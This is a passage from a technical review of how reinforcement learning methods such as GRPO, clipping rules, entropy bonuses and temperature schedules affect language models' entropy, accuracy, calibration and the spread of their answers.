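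Yu and colleagues also measured the effective number of different strategies among correct solutions, as a share of the starting model's number. GRPO kept 94.2% for the 3B model and 89.6% for the 7B model. Clip-Cov kept 96.0% for the 3B model and, before its failure, 93.5% for the 7B model. KL-Cov kept 94.8% and 92.3%. The full *DAPO* recipe kept less than GRPO, at 91.1% and 88.8%, even though it includes clip-higher.

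EP-GRPO, a 2026 method, did best on this measure. It weights advantages by the entropy of the model's predictions and adds a signal based on how the policy's log-probabilities differ from a reference model's. It kept 99.9% and 96.2% of strategies, but its average accuracy was slightly below GRPO's at both sizes. *HEALing Entropy Collapse*, which addresses training on very few examples, also prioritises certain tokens. It concentrates on "forking" tokens, where the reasoning can branch, so that trivial wording doesn't dominate the regularisation.

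### Reweighting positive advantages

Training only on positive advantages lowered entropy most, so Jin and colleagues control entropy by multiplying the loss on tokens with positive advantages by a weight λ between 0 and 1. In the entropy-guided version, λ starts at 0 and the target entropy is 0.2 nats. After each step, λ falls by 0.05 if entropy is below the target and rises by 0.05 otherwise. Unlike the adaptive bonus, this rule also responds when entropy is too high, because a larger λ lowers it.

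On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, entropy ended at 0.187 nats and average accuracy was 45.7%, the highest in the study by a small margin. Two other versions raise λ on a fixed schedule, one over the second half of training and one from epoch to epoch. Both scored about 45%, but their final entropies were 0.330 and 0.052 nats.

The method also held entropy near its target on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but its average accuracy was only 21.6%, compared with 21.4% for GRPO with the same four updates per batch. Reducing the number of updates helped this model far more. GRPO with one update per batch reached 26.0%. He et al. also found that making one update per batch avoided premature collapse and eventually gave better test results.

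### The methods side by side

Jin and colleagues tested most of these methods on the same model and data, so their results are the best basis for comparison. Except in the fixed bonus row, the numbers below come from their runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with four updates per batch. Accuracy and coverage are averages over five maths benchmarks, with coverage measured over 64 attempts. "Untested" means there seems to be no published test of that method on its own.

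| Method | Final entropy (nats) | Accuracy (%) | Coverage (%) | Calibration | Hedging and range of views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, both limits 0.2 | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 | Baseline | Baseline |
| Fixed entropy bonus | Depends on weight | Not reported | Not reported | Smaller rise in log-probabilities; ECE untested | Hedging untested; closer to raters' preferences in one restricted version |
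| Adaptive bonus, target 0.2 | 0.197 | 43.1 | 72.1 | Untested | Untested |
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.366 | 0.309 | 45.4 | 73.8 | Untested | Untested |
| Clip-higher, upper limit 0.28 | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 | Untested | Untested |
| Lower limit 0.28 | 0.016 | 43.9 | 67.8 | Untested | Untested |
| Lower limit 0.12 | 0.047 | 42.2 | 69.4 | Untested | Untested |
| No clipping | 0.067 | 45.0 | 72.0 | Untested | Untested |
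| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0 | 75.8 | Untested | Untested |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5 | 74.4 | Untested | Untested |
| Entropy-guided reweighting | 0.187 | 45.7 | 73.2 | Untested | Untested |

Final entropy varies by a factor of more than 30, but accuracy stays between 42.2% and 45.7%. Coverage varies more, and every method that ended with entropy above 0.1 nats had higher coverage than ordinary GRPO. Small differences in coverage mean little, since one question on either AIME test changes the average by 0.67 points. The entropy figures come from the last training step, while the scores come from the checkpoint that did best on AIME 2025.

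Ordinary GRPO outperformed all four alternatives on LiveCodeBench, the coding benchmark outside the training domain, a difference that the maths averages don't show. It scored 12.4%, compared with 5.9% for clip-higher, 7.9% for Clip-Cov, 7.6% for KL-Cov and 6.9% for entropy-guided reweighting. The alternatives might not do worse if the model were also trained on coding problems.

### More random tokens and better-placed doubt

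An entropy bonus depends only on the model's probabilities. Suppose the model gives Canberra 70%, Sydney 20% and Melbourne 10% both when asked for Australia's capital and when asked which of the three hosted the 1956 Olympics. The bonus lowers the probability of Canberra by the same amount in both cases, although Canberra is the right answer only to the first question. To make the model's uncertainty more useful, training would have to increase it on questions the model tends to get wrong and decrease it on the others, which the bonus alone can't do.

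A model can meet a target for average entropy without any doubt about its answer. In a 20-token reply, an average of 0.2 nats per token adds up to 4 nats, all of which can come from variation in wording while the probability of "Canberra" stays at 100%. This may partly explain why the answers of ProRL and DAPO-32B became more concentrated even as their token-level entropy rose.

Clipping and reweighting don't reward confidence that matches accuracy either. Take the questions on which answer A is right 60% of the time and the model gives it a probability q. If positive advantages have a weight of λ, the average push on A's log-odds is

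q(1 − q)·[0.6λ − 0.4 + (1 − λ)q]

With λ = 1, this is the ordinary push of 0.2·q(1 − q). With λ = 0, the model learns only from negative advantages and the push is (q − 0.4)·q(1 − q), which is still positive when q is 60%, so even a perfectly calibrated model would drift towards certainty. Keeping entropy up may slow this drift in practice, but rewards for honest confidence address it directly.

The limited evidence on calibration is mixed. Jin and colleagues found that training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on only negative advantages produced a wider gap in log-probability between right and wrong responses than ordinary GRPO did, while training on only positive advantages produced a narrower one. But Li and colleagues, who measured ECE on a different model, found that training on only negative advantages gave the worst calibration.

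The Llama result also shows that reported entropy and reported confidence can be only loosely related. The model trained on negative advantages ended with an entropy of 2.18 nats, yet it gave its responses higher average probabilities than it had before training. Average log-probability is roughly the negative of policy entropy, so the two measurements probably come from different points in the run, during which entropy fluctuated widely.

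The KL penalty largely prevented the rise in ECE in Li and colleagues' experiments. But when He and colleagues applied a KL penalty of weight 0.001 in a second stage of training, it pulled the model back towards the reference model, and performance on AIME 2024 improved little after that.

We can only guess from the rules how they affect hedging. Clip-higher lets the probability of a rare "I think" rise further when the phrase appears in right answers, but it does the same for a rare "definitely", regardless of whether either phrase accurately describes the model's confidence.

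The lower clipping limit matters more for minority views than the upper one. If a reward favours the majority, a view that the model gives 30% of the time will tend to have a negative advantage. If its probability fell by the full 20% that the limit allows in every round, it would drop below 1% after 16 rounds. Clip-higher leaves the lower limit unchanged. Tightening that limit to 0.12 would only delay the drop to 27 rounds, because the reward would still favour the majority's answer. An entropy bonus can change the final result of training, as in Xiao and colleagues' preference matching, but it reproduces the raters' proportions only at the right weight.

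## Temperature in training and in use

Temperature has three uses that are easy to confuse. During reinforcement learning, it controls how varied the sampled responses are, and training on those responses then changes the network. When people use the finished model, it controls how varied the replies are, but the network stays the same. Researchers can also use temperature to rescale a trained model's probabilities and get better confidence scores, without sampling any text from them. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) points out that people fit a calibration temperature to data with known answers, but usually set a finished model's sampling temperature by hand, according to how varied they want the text to be.

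When there are two possible answers, temperature divides the log-odds by T. If a model gives one answer a probability of 98% and the other 2%, the odds are 49 to 1. At T = 2, the odds fall to √49, or 7 to 1, so the probabilities become 87.5% and 12.5%.

### The temperature of training samples

GRPO learns by comparing responses to the same prompt, so the responses must differ. According to the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, entropy either started very low or collapsed within about 100 steps in runs with a training temperature of 0.6, and these runs then learned slowly and stalled. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), reward and competition-maths accuracy fell considerably early in training at a temperature of 0.6. At 1.2, reward started lower but rose steadily and overtook the reward at 0.6.

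A higher training temperature isn't always better. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) compared 0.6, 0.85 and 1.0, and found that 0.85 gave the highest benchmark scores. Entropy rose steadily at 0.85, whereas at 1.0 early rewards were 3–4% lower and entropy later fell.

Raising the temperature may not prevent entropy collapse either. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SCOPE-RL*, varied the temperature in ordinary GRPO and found that entropy fell steadily at every setting. The earlier analysis of single updates suggests why. A higher temperature makes the model sample unlikely tokens more often. Rewarding an unlikely token raises entropy and penalising one lowers it, so the two effects can largely cancel.

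The team separated these effects by adding 64 responses to each batch of 4,096. Right answers sampled at high temperature raised entropy, while wrong ones made it fall even faster than under GRPO. Their method therefore adds only right answers, sampled at

T = 1 + H₀ − H, kept between 0.8 and 1.2

where H is current entropy and H₀ is the target. Average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks was 54.8% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 51.6% under GRPO, and two other models gained about two points.

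### Temperature schedules

Some recipes raise the temperature as entropy falls. In *POLARIS*, An, Xie and colleagues start near the temperature at which accuracy begins to decline. After each stage of training, they look for a higher temperature that restores the earlier variety of responses, measured by the share of four-word sequences that are distinct. They trained their 7B model at 0.7, then 1.0, then 1.1, and their 4B model at 1.4, then 1.45, then 1.5. They report that this worked better than a constant temperature.

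Liao, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Efficiency and Exploration in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, adjust the temperature at every step to hold entropy at its starting level H₀:

T_next = T·(1 + T·ln(H₀/H) / (ln V + ln ln V))

V is the size of the vocabulary. With 150,000 tokens and T = 1, halving the entropy raises the temperature by only 5%. The formula assumes that one token has nearly all the probability and the rest are about equally unlikely, so a slight flattening adds up over very many tokens.

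This schedule kept entropy stable, but the temperature had to keep rising. That suggests the network's own probabilities, which users get at T = 1, were still sharpening. Another version, in which the target fell by up to 10% over the last two-fifths of training, gave slightly higher accuracy on single attempts but lower coverage over 16 attempts.

Other recipes lower the temperature during training. *Kimi K2*, a blog summary of the model's technical report, describes a temperature that starts high and later decays. *Temperature as a Meta-Policy* (Dang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learns which temperature to use as training proceeds. It calculates how probable each sampled response would have been at ten temperatures from 0.6 to 1.5, then favours the temperatures that make high-scoring responses more likely. The chosen temperature was about 1.3 after a warm-up period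 and gradually fell.

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Internalize the Temperature*, waited until entropy had collapsed below 0.08 nats. In one run, they then resumed reinforcement learning with a sampling temperature of 1.2. In another, they first trained the network to reproduce, at temperature 1, the probabilities it had produced at temperature 1.2. This raised entropy above 0.12 nats, and they then resumed ordinary training. The ten most probable tokens at each position hardly changed, and accuracy stayed stable while entropy recovered.

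The table compares these methods with runs that didn't use them. Liao and colleagues measured coverage over 16 attempts and the other teams over eight, and each team used its own set of maths benchmarks.

| Study and model size | Temperature during training | Accuracy (%) | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues, 1.5B | Adjusted to hold entropy steady | 51.2 → 51.4 | 79.8 → 81.8 |
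| Dang and colleagues, 1.5B | Rising from 0.9 to 1.5, against a constant 0.9 | 42.0 → 42.8 | 60.8 → 59.7 |
| Dang and colleagues, 1.5B | Learned, against a constant 0.9 | 42.0 → 44.5 | 60.8 → 63.8 |
| Yang and colleagues, 8B | 1.2 after the collapse | 34.3 → 35.9 | 51.6 → 52.7 |
| Yang and colleagues, 8B | 1.2 trained into the network after the collapse | 34.3 → 36.6 | 51.6 → 54.7 |

Most of the gains are small, and the rising schedule in the second row lowered coverage. In that study, a constant temperature of 1.5 gave similar accuracy (42.6%) and higher coverage (62.1%). The results don't show whether temperature should rise or fall during training, partly because the right level depends on the starting model.

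Neither the three studies in the table nor An and colleagues appear to have measured calibration. The schedules change which responses the model learns from, but the reward still does not depend on confidence, so there is little reason to expect the schedules to make confidence match accuracy.

Two other methods use more than one temperature. *TGRL* (2026) combines responses sampled at a low temperature with others sampled at a higher one. With the low temperature fixed at 0.3, a 4B model learned fastest when the higher one was 1.2, and performance collapsed only when the two were too close. *Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR* (2025) switches between two temperatures within a response, depending on the entropy at each token.

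### Rescaling probabilities after training

In the best-known evidence for repairing calibration with temperature, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that T = 2.5 largely fixed the calibration of their RLHF models on three evaluations. On a two-option question, this temperature would turn a probability of 98% into 83%. The researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that temperature can't repair.

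Rescaling by temperature never changes which answer is most probable, so accuracy stays the same if the model always gives that answer. On two-option questions, using the same temperature for every question also preserves their ranking by confidence, so the AUROC doesn't change. Rescaling can correct confidence that is too high throughout, but it can't recover lost information about which answers are wrong.

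Researchers later found that a single temperature often isn't enough for good calibration. After Tian and colleagues fitted one to GPT-4's answer probabilities, those probabilities were still considerably worse calibrated than the confidence the model stated in words.

An invented example shows one reason. Suppose training moved a model's answers to one question from 70/30 to 98/2 and its answers to another from 60/40 to 90/10. The temperature that restores the original split is ln 49 / ln(7/3), or about 4.6, for the first question and ln 9 / ln 1.5, or about 5.4, for the second. No single temperature restores both exactly, although T = 5 comes close. The last two rows of the table show more serious cases.

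| Before training | After training | Temperature needed | Result at T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70/30 | 98/2 | 4.6 | 69/31 |
| 60/40 | 90/10 | 5.4 | 61/39 |
| 95/5 | 98/2 | 1.3 | 69/31 |
| 40/60 | 90/10 | None | 61/39 |

The questions in the first and third rows both end at 98/2, so any single temperature gives them the same split, even though the model was originally much more confident on one than on the other. In the last row, training reversed the model's preference, and no temperature can restore the original one.

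Reinforcement learning can easily produce such cases. At the KL-penalised optimum derived earlier, training adds to the log-odds an amount that depends on the difference in reward. Temperature divides the log-odds, so a single temperature can undo the addition on every question only if the amounts added were proportional to the original log-odds.

One solution is to vary the temperature. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (2024) predicts a separate temperature for each token, using a method learned from a set of instructions and responses. It improved the calibration of models trained with RLHF by 10–50% compared with earlier methods. An adaptive method could in principle use 4.6 for the first question in the table and 1.3 for the third, but only if something in the network still distinguishes them. It also can't restore the order in the last row, because dividing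 all the logits by the same positive number never changes their order.

Fine-tuning can bring a model's outputs closer to a target probability distribution than raising the temperature does. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) measured this distance for models of different sizes. For Qwen3-14B, raising the temperature from 1 to 5 reduced the distance from 0.246 to 0.151, while fine-tuning reduced it to about 0.1 at T = 1. For the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increased the distance from 0.313 to 0.416.

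### Sampling answers for users

Temperatures of 4 or 5 are usable only for rescaling probabilities over a few permitted answers. When a model writes text, temperatures this high raise the probability of every unsuitable token in the vocabulary. Suppose one token is suitable and has a probability of 99.9%, while 100,000 unsuitable tokens share the remaining 0.1% equally. The suitable token's probability falls to 98% at T = 1.2, 68% at T = 1.5 and 9% at T = 2. Even at T = 1.2, 100 tokens sampled in a row under these conditions would all be suitable only 12% of the time, compared with 90% at T = 1.

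Real probabilities are less even, but models break down over a similarly narrow range of temperatures. An and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B's accuracy on competition maths was stable at temperatures from 0.6 to 1.4, declined slightly up to 1.55 and then collapsed. After 800 steps of reinforcement learning, the usable range had shifted to higher temperatures, which would be expected if training had sharpened the probabilities.

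Even if the text stays coherent, a higher temperature only changes how often each answer appears. It doesn't teach the model to express uncertainty. If a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 98% and "Sydney" 2% at T = 1, then at T = 2 one user in eight gets "Sydney", perhaps with no more hedging than the users who get "Canberra".

Higher temperatures can make a rare hedge more common without making it informative. If "I think" opens 1% of a model's answers at T = 1 and a plain opening the other 99%, the hedge's share rises to 9% at T = 2. But if the hedge was equally common before right and wrong answers at T = 1, it still is. Even at their maximum temperatures, the models that Zhou and colleagues tested produced more strengtheners than hedges. The researchers concluded that calibrating a model's probabilities and calibrating its language are separate problems.

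### Temperature and the spread of opinions

Sampling at a higher temperature can bring a model's answers closer to the spread of human opinion. *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions* (2024) found this for GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose answers became less concentrated on one option. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that models' answers matched survey populations better at higher temperatures, while at low temperatures the answers to several questions collapsed onto very few options. Higher temperatures also produced more invalid responses, a compromise the paper describes as unavoidable.

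Raising the temperature can make responses incoherent. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), which compared models' answers about emotions with cultural norms, found that most models gave incoherent responses at T = 2 and that Qwen's were gibberish. At T = 1.5, the open models' text was readable, but over 70% of the responses didn't follow the required format, so the researchers used T = 1 for those models. Changing the temperature also barely changed the number of answer options that most models effectively used.

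A model's answers can match the spread of people's opinions without matching the opinions themselves. Suppose a model says yes 99% of the time when asked whether a city should close its centre to cars. If 80% of residents support the closure, a temperature of 3.3 would restore the 80/20 split. If 80% oppose it, no temperature can bring the model's "yes" below 50%. Entropy alone can't reveal this error. The GPT-3.5 study found real cases in which the model's answers had the same entropy as people's but very different proportions.

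Telling a model more about the person it should simulate can increase the variety of its answers more than raising the temperature does. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) tested this on a six-item questionnaire with five possible answers to each item. Real people's answers averaged 2.20 bits of entropy, close to the maximum of 2.32. Without information about a respondent, the simulated answers had only 1.24 bits. Conditioning the model on one other questionnaire raised this to 2.01 bits at the same temperature, and no increase in temperature produced a comparable improvement. At least in this test, the network could still produce much of the missing variety when given a more informative prompt.
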